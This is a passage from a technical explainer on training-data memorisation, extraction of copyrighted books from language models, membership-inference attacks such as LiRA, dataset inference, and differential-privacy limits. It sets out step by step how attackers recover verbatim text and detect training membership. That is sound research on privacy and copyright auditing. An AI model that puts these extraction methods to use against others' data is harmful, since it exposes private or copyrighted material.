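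They moved through each book ten characters at a time. At every position, they gave the model 50 tokens as a prompt and calculated the probability of the next 50 under top-k sampling. A book's coverage is the share of its characters that lie inside at least one continuation whose probability reaches a chosen threshold. These are the results for two of the books:

| Model | Book | Coverage at 1% | Coverage at 10% | Coverage at 50% |
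|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

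All three models were trained on Books3, but most models had memorised little or nothing of most books, so inclusion in the training data was not enough for a book to be memorised. Even Llama 3.1 70B reached the study's main threshold, a generation probability of 0.1%, on only about 0.6% of passages drawn at random from Books3. At the same threshold, its coverage of the Harry Potter book was about 96%.

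Coverage is a generous measure because a character counts as covered if any one of the continuations that include it succeeds. Fifty tokens are roughly 200 characters, so about 20 overlapping continuations include any given character.

Popular books tended to be the most memorised, probably because the web contains many quotations from them and other copies. But models of similar size differed greatly on the same book. For *The Alchemist*, coverage was 49.1% with Llama 3.1 70B, 5.8% with Qwen 2.5 72B and 3.9% with DeepSeek V1 67B. It isn't known whether the last two were trained on Books3.

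The result also depends on the length of the prompt. Llama 3.1 70B's coverage of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* was about 12.5% with 50-token prompts and nearly 80% with 800-token prompts. Anyone using the longer prompts would already need to have much of the book, so the higher figure is better evidence of what the model has stored than of what a reader could get out of it.

The researchers got Llama 3.1 70B to produce a nearly exact copy of a whole 304-page Harry Potter book from only its first few words. They had the model continue the text and kept feeding its own output back as the next prompt. The copy had a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1. They don't consider this result typical of the other books.

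To check for false positives, the same researchers tested Llama models on four books published in 2025, after the models were trained. Apart from copyright notices and well-known quotations, nothing came near the 0.1% threshold. They also tested Phi 4, a Microsoft model not trained on whole copyrighted books, on a book by the essayist Ta-Nehisi Coates. Phi 4 could complete only four short passages, including verses from the King James Bible and a line from a speech by Barack Obama, which it had probably learned elsewhere.

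A threshold of 0.1% therefore misses a lot of memorisation. Cooper and colleagues later set a lower one by pairing four books in Llama 3.1's training data with newer control books by the same authors. For *The Da Vinci Code*, the control was Dan Brown's 2025 novel *The Secret of Secrets*. They removed older quotations from each control, such as the lines from Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven" in the control for *The Hunger Games*. They then used the highest generation probability in the remaining text as the threshold.

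For the 70B model, the thresholds ranged from 10^−27 to 10^−21. A 50-token passage with a probability of 10^−21 has a loss of about 0.97 nats per token, or a perplexity of 2.6. The model predicts such a passage unusually well but is extremely unlikely to reproduce it in full when sampled.

| Book | Coverage at the book's own threshold | Coverage at 100,000 times that threshold |
|---|---|---|
| *The Da Vinci Code* | 68.5% | 55.6% |
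| *The Hunger Games* | 53.3% | 46.4% |
| *We Were Eight Years in Power* | 31.3% | 28.4% |

The fourth book, the thriller *Killer Instinct*, showed practically no memorisation, with just one passage above the threshold.

Unlike the Wikipedia test, this method has no guaranteed false-positive rate, because each threshold comes from the most predictable passage in a single control book, and another book might have contained a more predictable one. In the earlier study, one passage from an unseen 2025 novel had a probability slightly above 10^−16, although only with prompts of at least 200 tokens. This uncertainty doesn't change the overall result, since the second column shows that coverage of *The Da Vinci Code* is still more than half at a threshold of 10^−16.

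Nobody could realistically extract most of this memorised text by sampling from the model. If the model has a 10^−21 probability of producing a passage, a 95% chance of seeing it requires 3 × 10^21 attempts, which would take nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand attempts per second. Cooper and colleagues therefore call a passage extractably memorised only if it clears the matched threshold and the model is also almost certain to produce it within a realistic number of attempts.

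With a limit of 100,000 attempts per passage, 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* was extractable word for word, compared with the 68.5% that counted as memorised. Allowing up to five token edits in each 50-token passage raised the extractable share to 18.7%. The limit is only illustrative, and random sampling isn't always the most efficient method. Beam search, which keeps several of the most probable partial continuations at each step, can recover some improbable passages with about as much computation as 20 random attempts.

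Deployed chat models have also reproduced training text. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) discusses a German case in which the text was song lyrics.

### Does reproduction prove memorisation?

Two papers from 2025 argue that a model can reproduce a text without having memorised it. Morris and colleagues argue that the right prompt can make a language model output almost any string. Researchers have tried to rule this out by limiting the length of the prompt, or by allowing only the words that came before the passage in the training data. Even then, the model might produce the text through general ability, just as it can answer a sum it has never seen.

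Liu and colleagues' evidence came from the retrained model described earlier, which still completed about 40% of the passages they had deleted from its training data. The share was similar for models with about 350 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

Cooper and colleagues agree that a prompt can make a model produce text it has not memorised. They used a published method that searches for a prompt shorter than the text it produces. It found a 14-token prompt for a 17-token quotation from the ice hockey player Wayne Gretzky, which Llama 2 13B could well have memorised. It also found a 22-token prompt for a 23-token remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model was trained. Success with this method is therefore weak evidence of memorisation. Completing 50 tokens of ordinary text is much stronger evidence, because models almost never do this with comparable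 text they have not seen.

Their reply to the second argument is that near-duplicates of many deleted passages remained in the training data. Liu and colleagues had removed only exact copies of each 50-token sequence. When they took a random sample of the passages the model could still complete and searched the training data for close variants, they found near-duplicates of every one. They then deleted everything that shared at least five consecutive tokens with a passage, and the retrained model completed only about 1% of the passages. Many of those were simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals.

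The passages also made the test easier than usual. The prompts and continuations were only 25 tokens long, half the standard length, and such short continuations are often formulaic. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), which repeated the set-up with OLMo 2 1B, reports that many of the passages the model could complete were software licences and other boilerplate.

The two sides therefore disagree less about the facts than about what counts as a member of the training data. Liu and colleagues themselves found no sign that the model had produced a complex passage independently. They mainly object to deciding membership by checking for shared sequences of tokens.

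One of their experiments remains a problem for any definition based on similarity. They took recent texts of about 250 tokens and fine-tuned models on up to 2,000 corrupted versions of each. Even a model with 500 million parameters learned to complete the original word for word when about half of the tokens in each version had been replaced at random. If near-duplicates can differ by only a few tokens, as in the book tests, the original would still count as a non-member, even though the model had learned it from the corrupted versions.

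The matched comparison and the measure that Morris and colleagues prefer both correct for predictability. Morris and colleagues compare the probability of a text under two models, as in the reference ratio. In the matched comparison, Cooper and colleagues compare the probabilities that one model gives to different texts. Suppose that training raises the probability of an odd passage from 10^−60 to 10^−40. The two-model measure would show about 66 bits of memorisation, but the matched comparison would show none, because the model gives some ordinary unseen passages a probability far above 10^−40. The matched comparison might also count a passage as memorised when it was only unusually predictable from the start.

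The matched test also needs suitable non-members, which don't always exist. For example, there are no new Sherlock Holmes stories by Arthur Conan Doyle, so a test of the existing ones would have to use other detective fiction for comparison. Cooper and colleagues accept such looser comparisons if researchers describe them clearly.

The objections are convincing against short matches and specially constructed prompts, but not against long passages that the model gives a far higher probability than comparable unseen text. Even a long match doesn't show where the model learned the passage. For example, the passages Phi 4 completed from the Coates book quote the Bible and Obama's speeches, which appear on many websites. Anyone arguing that a developer trained on a particular book would need matches from parts of it that aren't quoted elsewhere.

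### Do a model's weights contain a copy?

Copyright law restricts making and distributing copies, so it matters whether a model that has memorised a book contains a copy of it in its weights (parameters). Legal scholars have proposed two readings.

On the first reading, memorised text in the weights is a copy even if no one can extract it. Cooper and Grimmelmann argue that a model can reproduce memorised text only if its parameters encode that text, because it could not come from anywhere else. The relevant figure for *The Da Vinci Code* would then be closer to the 68.5% that the model has memorised.

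On the second reading, a model contains a copy of a work only if the work is easy to extract. Lemley and Cooper expect courts to take this functional approach under current US law, though they find the result unsatisfying as policy. The relevant figure would then be closer to the 12.3% extractable within 100,000 attempts, or lower if a court required easier extraction.

The choice between the two readings matters most for models that anyone can download. If the weights contain a copy, each download could count as distributing it, and US courts can order the destruction of infringing copies. According to the 200-book study, a developer could still argue that the copy is fair use, which US law permits without the owner's consent. That argument may be harder to make when the model itself is the product.

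Courts in Europe have reached opposite conclusions about whether a model contains copies of its training data. In November 2025, a court in Munich found that ChatGPT incorporated a copy of song lyrics that had appeared in its outputs. The same year, the High Court in London found that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of the photographs at issue. US judges have rejected the claim that a model is a derivative work simply because a developer trained it on someone's work. According to Lemley and Cooper, US judges have not yet decided whether a model that has memorised a work contains a copy of it.

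## When does the gap reveal that a text was in the training data?

An outsider can sometimes infer that a model was trained on a text even when nobody could get the model to reproduce it. The gap must be large compared with the ordinary variation in scores between texts. A single text that appeared once in pretraining rarely has a large enough gap, but texts from a small fine-tuning set often do. Averaging over a large collection of texts can make even a tiny gap detectable.

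### From an average gap to an attack

Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, proved that an average gap always gives an attacker some advantage if the loss has an upper limit. In their set-up, a referee tosses a fair coin to decide whether to show the attacker a random training text or a fresh text from the same source. The attacker can query the model and must guess whether the text was in the training data. The advantage is the detection rate minus the false-positive rate, so random guessing gives 0 and perfect accuracy gives 1.

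Suppose that the loss always lies between 0 and B. The attacker measures the loss L on the text, then answers "non-member" with probability L/B and "member" otherwise. On average, this gives:

detection rate = 1 − (average loss on members) / B

false-positive rate = 1 − (average loss on non-members) / B

advantage = (average loss on non-members − average loss on members) / B = average gap / B

For the small news models in the second section, the average gap in accuracy was about 0.165. If a wrong prediction counts as a loss of 1 and a right one as 0, B is 1. An attacker who checks one random token per article, and answers "member" whenever the model predicts it correctly, therefore has an advantage of about 0.165.

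The loss in nats has no upper limit, because −ln p grows without bound as p approaches zero. But if no document's average loss exceeded 5 nats, the gap of 0.0221 nats in the OLMo 2 experiment would give this attacker an advantage of only 0.004. A better attack can gain a much larger advantage from the same gap, as the next calculation shows.

A small average gap doesn't guarantee privacy either. Yeom and colleagues designed a training program that adds artificial examples to the data, each computed from a real example and a secret key. Anyone with the key can recompute the artificial examples for a suspected member of the training data and check whether the model predicts their labels. In theory, this identifies nearly every member while barely changing the average gap, and it also worked in practice with image classifiers.

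That attack needs tampered software, but uneven memorisation can hide a leak without any tampering. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues cite an audit of medical imaging models in which an attack barely beat chance overall but could infer membership almost perfectly for some patients, who came disproportionately from under-represented groups.

### Why a clear average can fail on single texts

Suppose that the scores of members and non-members follow two bell curves of equal width, with the members' curve d standard deviations higher. The difference between a random member's score and a random non-member's score then has a mean of d and a standard deviation of √2. The AUC is the chance that this difference is positive:

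AUC = Φ(d/√2)

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. To flag only 1% of non-members, the threshold has to be 2.33 standard deviations above their mean, so:

detection rate at 1% false positives = Φ(d − 2.33)

| d | AUC | Detection rate at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 1.3% |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 3.4% |
| 1 | 0.76 | 9% |
| 2 | 0.92 | 37% |
| 3 | 0.98 | 75% |

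With d = 1, members score clearly higher on average, but the threshold is still 1.33 standard deviations above the average member's score, so the test misses about 91% of members.

The value of d is the gap divided by the standard deviation of the scores, so an attacker can raise d by reducing the variation. If the losses of different documents have a standard deviation of 0.5 nats, a gap of 0.0221 gives a d of only 0.04 for the plain loss. A good reference model removes most of the variation but keeps the gap. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues prove that if the reference model trains the same way on the other half of the data, a member's expected reference ratio equals the average gap between test and training loss.

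In the OLMo 2 experiment, d was about 1 with the exact control. Two bell curves with that separation would allow an advantage of 0.38, almost a hundred times the 0.004 above.

Real scores don't follow such neat curves. The exact control gave an AUC of 0.767, close to the formula's prediction, but a detection rate of 3.8% instead of the predicted 9%, because some kinds of non-member had unusually high scores. In *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) measured how much fine-tuning lowered the loss on each token and also found extreme values. About 1.8% of the tokens in members lay more than three standard deviations from the mean, compared with 0.3% for a bell curve. The formula is therefore a better guide to the AUC than to detection at low false-positive rates.

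### Averaging over many texts

If an attacker averages the scores of m independent texts, the distance between the two means stays the same but the standard deviation shrinks by a factor of √m, so the separation grows from d to d√m. With d = 0.1, a single text is almost useless as evidence, but averaging 100 texts gives a separation of 1, and averaging 900 gives 3.

This assumes the attacker knows the average score of non-members. If the attacker has to estimate it from m held-out texts, the separation is only d√(m/2), so the test needs twice as many texts in each group.

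The test can go wrong in practice, for example if the developer used only part of the collection. If only a tenth of the texts were in the training data, the average difference is a tenth as large and the test needs 100 times as many texts.

The scores may also be correlated, for example because all the texts come from one book and the model has learned a lot about the book's subject elsewhere. If every pair of scores has correlation ρ, the separation cannot exceed d/√ρ, however many texts the attacker adds. With d = 0.1 and ρ = 0.01, the limit is 1.

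The most serious problem arises when the held-out texts differ slightly from the suspected ones, because averaging over many texts makes this difference easier to detect, just as it does the gap. Suppose the model trained on neither group, but the suspected texts score 0.05 standard deviations higher for some other reason. A test designed to raise a false alarm 5% of the time would raise one about 10% of the time with 100 texts per group, and about 80% of the time with 5,000.

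### The likelihood-ratio attack

The likelihood-ratio attack, or LiRA, is one of the strongest known tests for single texts. Carlini, Chien and colleagues proposed it in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*. It works as follows:

1. The attacker collects a pool of texts like those in the target model's training data, including the text in question.
2. The attacker trains many reference models of the same design as the target, each on a random half of the pool. With 128 reference models, about 64 will have trained on any given text.
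3. For each text, the attacker measures the loss of every reference model. One bell curve is fitted to the losses of the models that trained on the text, and another to the losses of those that didn't.
4. The attacker measures the target model's loss on the text and divides the height of the first curve at that value by the height of the second.
5. If this ratio is above a chosen threshold, the attacker calls the text a member.

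Suppose a text's loss averages 2.40 across models that trained on it and 2.46 across models that didn't, with a standard deviation of 0.03 in both groups. If the target model's loss is 2.41, that loss is about 3.8 times as likely if the target trained on the text as if it didn't. With a standard deviation of 0.10, it would be only 1.13 times as likely. LiRA therefore corrects for both the text's difficulty and how much its loss varies between models, while a single reference model can correct only for difficulty.

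An attacker who can't train models on the text can use a weaker version of the attack, which only checks how unusual the target model's loss on the text would be for a model not trained on it.

### How well does LiRA work on pretrained models?

Training hundreds of language models is expensive, so for years nobody knew whether membership tests failed on such models because the tests were weak or because there was little to detect. To address this, Hayes and colleagues trained more than 4,000 models with the GPT-2 design on C4, a large collection of web text, for their 2025 study of strong attacks. The models had between 10 million and 1 billion parameters, and the largest training sets contained about 50 million texts.

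The first experiment tested how many reference models LiRA needs. Against a model with 140 million parameters, LiRA's AUC was 0.594 with 4 reference models and 0.678 with 64. Going from 128 to 256 improved it by only 0.2%, so the remaining tests used 128. Another attack, RMIA, did better than LiRA with 4 reference models (0.643) but worse with 64 (0.658).

The main comparison used models that were each trained for a single pass on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio from earlier research on how best to use a fixed amount of computation.

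| Parameters | AUC of LiRA |
|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.592 |
| 85 million | 0.699 |
| 140 million | 0.683 |
| 302 million | 0.689 |
| 489 million | 0.547 |
| 604 million | 0.654 |
| 1,018 million | 0.553 |

LiRA beat chance at every size but never reached 0.7. Hayes and colleagues had expected results to stay roughly level because the data grew in proportion to the model, and the scaling law for the plain loss also predicts this. They don't have a full explanation for the uneven results, but they note that small differences between training runs can change which texts the attack identifies, and that 20 tokens per parameter may not be the right ratio for a fair comparison.

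When they instead trained every model on the same 8.3 million texts, the detection rate rose steadily with model size. They repeated this experiment 16 times, so the trend is more reliable than the ups and downs in the table.

For models with 140 million parameters trained for one pass, the AUC peaked at 0.753 with about 1 million training texts and was below 0.7 for much smaller and much larger training sets. The smallest set had 50,000 texts, which is only about 390 updates at the batch size used, so that model had probably learned too little to memorise much.

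Repetition made a larger difference. A model with 44 million parameters gave an AUC of 0.620 after one pass over its data, and 0.744 when trained for two passes on half as much data, which takes the same amount of computation. For a model with 140 million parameters trained on about 7 million texts, the AUC rose from 0.573 after the first of ten passes to 0.797 after the last. With about 524,000 texts, it rose from 0.604 after one pass to 0.864 after two and was almost 1 after 13.

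The improvement in AUC didn't always hold at very low false-positive rates, where the detection rate was sometimes lower after later passes than after earlier ones.

Results for individual texts were also unstable. Hayes and colleagues attacked 64 models, each trained on a different random half of the same pool of texts. On average, the attack assigned a text from the training data a 54% probability of having been there, and for a typical text this probability varied between models with a standard deviation of 14 percentage points. Longer texts, texts with unusual words and texts seen late in training tended to be easier to identify.

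Even the highest scores were often misleading, since 287 of the 1,000 top-scored texts were non-members. The other 713 were members (see the first section), compared with about 500 expected by chance. The pool held roughly 7 million members and 7 million non-members, so the detection rate was 0.010% at a false-positive rate of 0.004%.

Even the easiest of these members to extract would take about 230,000 attempts, which corresponds to a generation probability of about 10^−5. The paper gives the negative log-probability as about 5, so it appears to use base-10 logarithms. A natural logarithm would imply only about 340 attempts.

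### Pretrained and fine-tuned models

Duan and colleagues reported in 2024 that membership tests barely worked on pretrained models. They ran five tests on Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters, using the Pile's own training and test sets. On the Pile as a whole, the best AUC was 0.558, from the reference ratio on the largest model. Among the sources they tested, only GitHub code gave an AUC above 0.6.

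They attributed this to the large amount of training data, the small number of passes over it, and the overlap between members and non-members. They tested the first two explanations. At successive Pythia checkpoints, they compared texts from the latest 100 training steps with unseen texts. The AUC generally rose early in training, then fell as the model saw more data. In another family of models, trained for different numbers of passes, the AUC rose roughly in proportion to the number of passes.

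Weak attacks were part of the problem too. Duan and colleagues used a single public reference model, while Hayes and colleagues trained 128 matched ones and reached higher AUCs at most sizes. But the stronger attack requires access to similar data and a lot of computation, and it still missed most of the training texts. Models such as OLMo 2 1B also train on about 200 times as many tokens per parameter as the models Hayes and colleagues attacked, which probably makes their training texts harder to identify.

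Two attacks from 2026 reportedly work much better, but both target fine-tuned models. Ilić and colleagues look only at tokens where the fine-tuned model's top guess is wrong. Their score is the sum of the increases in the correct tokens' log-probabilities after fine-tuning, divided by the sum of the decreases. If the increases total 6 nats and the decreases total 2, the score is 3. The attack needs only the fine-tuned and original models, with no further training.

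On Wikipedia text, with GPT-2 fine-tuned for three passes, the attack by Ilić and colleagues detected 66.3% of members at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with 17.5% for the best previous attack in their comparison. They ran all the attacks under the same conditions but did not include LiRA with many reference models, so the results don't show that their attack is stronger than LiRA.

The fine-tuning method mattered more than model size. The table gives detection rates at a 1% false-positive rate for models fine-tuned on news articles, either by updating all parameters or with LoRA, which trains only small additional matrices.

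| Model | All parameters | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 82.6% | 1.5% |
| GPT-2 XL, 1.5 billion | 98.6% | 7.7% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 99.0% | 17.6% |

They tried only one LoRA setting, so these figures don't show how much protection other settings would give.

Chen and colleagues designed their attack to cope with tokens whose loss changes by an extreme amount. Suppose that fine-tuning lowers the loss on each of a member's ten tokens by 0.2 nats. In a ten-token non-member, it lowers the loss on the first token, a technical term common in the fine-tuning data, by 6 nats and raises the loss on each of the other nine by 0.1. The average fall is 0.51 nats for the non-member and 0.2 for the member, so a test based on the average wrongly ranks the non-member as more likely to be in the training data.

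The attack instead slides a window along the text and counts the positions where the total loss inside it has fallen. With a window of three tokens, the loss has fallen at all eight positions for the member but at only one for the non-member. The full attack averages the result over several window lengths.

The attack had an average AUC of 0.839 over eleven datasets, compared with 0.754 for the strongest of thirteen other attacks. It raised the detection rate at 1% false positives from 5.2% to 14.6%. In one experiment, fine-tuning lowered the loss by an average of 0.393 nats per token on members and 0.331 on non-members, so about 84% of the improvement on members came from general learning about that kind of text.

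These results are compatible with those of Duan and colleagues. Both 2026 studies fine-tuned models for three passes, mainly on sets of about 10,000 texts. Hayes and colleagues found that repeated passes over a small dataset make members much easier to identify. Ilić and colleagues describe attacks on pretrained models as an open challenge.

### Testing whole collections

*Excess Separability* (August 2026), a paper on detecting benchmark contamination, still described the presence of an individual text in pretraining data as close to undetectable. Testing a whole collection is much easier and fits many copyright disputes better, since an author usually has many passages to test.

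*LLM Dataset Inference* describes a test for whether a developer trained a model on an author's texts. The author provides published texts that the developer may have used, along with similar texts that have never been public, such as drafts. The tester splits each group in two, calculates many membership scores on the first halves, and fits a formula that gives most weight to the scores that best separate published from unpublished texts. The tester then applies the formula to the second halves and checks whether the average results for published and unpublished texts differ by more than chance would explain. Using separate halves prevents the formula from succeeding merely by fitting accidental features of the texts.

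With 1,000 texts, the method detected the training data in every tested part of the Pile, with p-values below 0.1. When both groups came from the validation data, all the p-values were above 0.5, so there were no false alarms. But a threshold of 0.1 is lenient for an accusation, because it allows one false alarm in ten tests even when the two groups match perfectly.

Unpublished texts rarely match published ones closely enough for a fair comparison. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) therefore replaces them with artificial texts. A language model trained on part of the author's work writes new endings for other passages, and these endings serve as non-members, meaning texts that were not in the training data. Because artificial text differs from real text, the tester trains two classifiers to tell them apart, one using only the words and one that also uses membership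 scores from the model being tested. If the scores improve the classification, that is evidence that the tested model trained on the real text.

On seven parts of the Pile, this method gave p-values of 0.04 or less for training data and 0.09 or more for unseen data. It classified everything correctly at a threshold of 0.05, but would have misclassified unseen legal texts as training data at the threshold of 0.1 used in the earlier paper.

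Both methods did worse when Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026) independently tested them on collections the size of a typical benchmark, in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*. They also tested a third method, CoDeC, which places another example from the same collection in front of each text. This usually helps a model predict an unfamiliar kind of text, so if it often makes the predictions worse, the model has probably seen the collection before.

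With 2,000 documents from each of four parts of the Pile and four sizes of Pythia, they obtained these results:

| Method | Correct results out of 32 | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real held-out texts | 28 | Missed the general web pages at every model size |
| Artificial held-out texts | 12 | Missed all the training data |
| CoDeC | 16 | Flagged the unseen data as well as the training data |

Zarzecki and colleagues suggest that 2,000 documents are too few to train a model that writes realistic artificial texts. Across 25 models, only 201 of their 335 test results were correct. The method that uses real held-out texts raised false alarms when a benchmark's training and test questions differed in style or difficulty. Zarzecki and colleagues conclude that developers' records of their training data are still better evidence than statistical tests.

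### Can a membership test prove that a developer used a text?

To prove that a model was trained on their text, an author has to show that the test has a low false-positive rate, meaning that a model trained without the text would rarely score as high on it. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that ordinary membership tests can't show this. Estimating the rate directly would mean training new versions of the model without the text, but outsiders rarely know the training data and couldn't afford the computation.

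Testing the existing model on other texts doesn't show how often a model that never saw the text in question would have a low loss on it. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, models that never saw a certain text have a loss of 0 on it half the time and 1 otherwise, depending on chance events in training, while every other unseen text always has a loss of 1. The other texts suggest that a model never has a low loss on a text it hasn't seen, but this happens half the time with the text in question.

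They also reject the usual choices of comparison text. Splitting texts by date has the problems described earlier. Even if the texts come from just before and just after the model's cutoff date, the developer may have collected that source a year earlier, so neither group would be in the training data. Drafts are also a poor comparison because they tend to be less polished than the final version.

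Publishing a text also changes what other people write. Suppose J. K. Rowling had chosen her hero's name at random from two equally likely options, Harry Potter and Leo Osborne. A model trained on Wikipedia and reviews, but not on the books, would still assign a higher probability to the published text than to the same text with "Leo Osborne" in it. The comparison would wrongly suggest that the developer had trained it on the books.

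Random choice solves the problem if it has no other effect on the training data, so the canaries described earlier can give a known false-positive rate. If a publisher hides a code chosen at random from N possible codes, and the model's training doesn't depend on the choice, then:

chance that the chosen code ranks in the top k ≤ k / N

The code has to be meaningless and invisible to ordinary readers, so that nobody quotes it elsewhere.

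This limits false accusations but doesn't make the test sensitive, as the CroissantLLM experiment showed. Publishers also have to plant the code before the developer collects the data, so the method can't help with texts that are already online.

Zhang and colleagues accept two other kinds of evidence. One is a watermark, a slight statistical preference for certain words that a publisher adds to its texts using a random key. A model trained on the texts may pick up this preference, and the publisher can test the model for it. The other is long verbatim extraction, discussed in the previous section.

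The objection is convincing when someone accuses a developer that keeps its data secret. It is weaker when someone can control or repeat the training. A developer can leave out a random selection of texts and test its model against them. With an open model, outsiders can repeat part of the training, as in the OLMo 2 experiment.

### The limit set by differential privacy

All these results depend on the attack, and a better one may appear. Differential privacy limits every possible attack, including attacks by someone who knows all the other training data. It requires developers to add enough randomness to training that no single record can change the outcome much. For any two datasets S and S′ that differ in one record, and any set Y of possible models:

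Pr[training on S gives a model in Y] ≤ e^ε × Pr[training on S′ gives a model in Y]

A smaller ε means stronger privacy. Let Y be the set of models that would lead an attacker to call a certain text a member. The formula then shows that the attacker can't give this answer more than e^ε times as often when the text is in the data as when it isn't:

detection rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate

Yeom and colleagues used this to prove that the attacker's advantage is at most e^ε − 1. This bound is informative only when ε is below about 0.69, because the advantage cannot exceed 1. Applying the definition to the answer "non-member" as well gives a tighter limit of (e^ε − 1) / (e^ε + 1).

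| ε | Highest possible detection rate at 1% false positives | Highest possible advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 0.05 |
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.46 |
| 2 | 7.4% | 0.76 |
| 4 | 55% | 0.96 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 0.999 |

These are upper limits, and real attacks may be much less successful. A large ε therefore means only that the guarantee no longer rules out leakage, and the model may not actually leak.

Google pretrained VaultGemma, a 1-billion-parameter model released in September 2025, entirely with differential privacy. Its guarantee has an ε of at most 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. It also allows an extra probability of about 10^−10, which raises the limit on the detection rate by the same amount. No attack can therefore detect more than about 7.4% of single sequences at a 1% false positive rate.

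The protection is weaker for a text that appears in several sequences, because the guarantee covers a change to only one sequence. For a text in two sequences, ε can be as high as 4 and the limit rises to about 55%. For a text in four, ε can reach 8, and the guarantee allows almost perfect detection.
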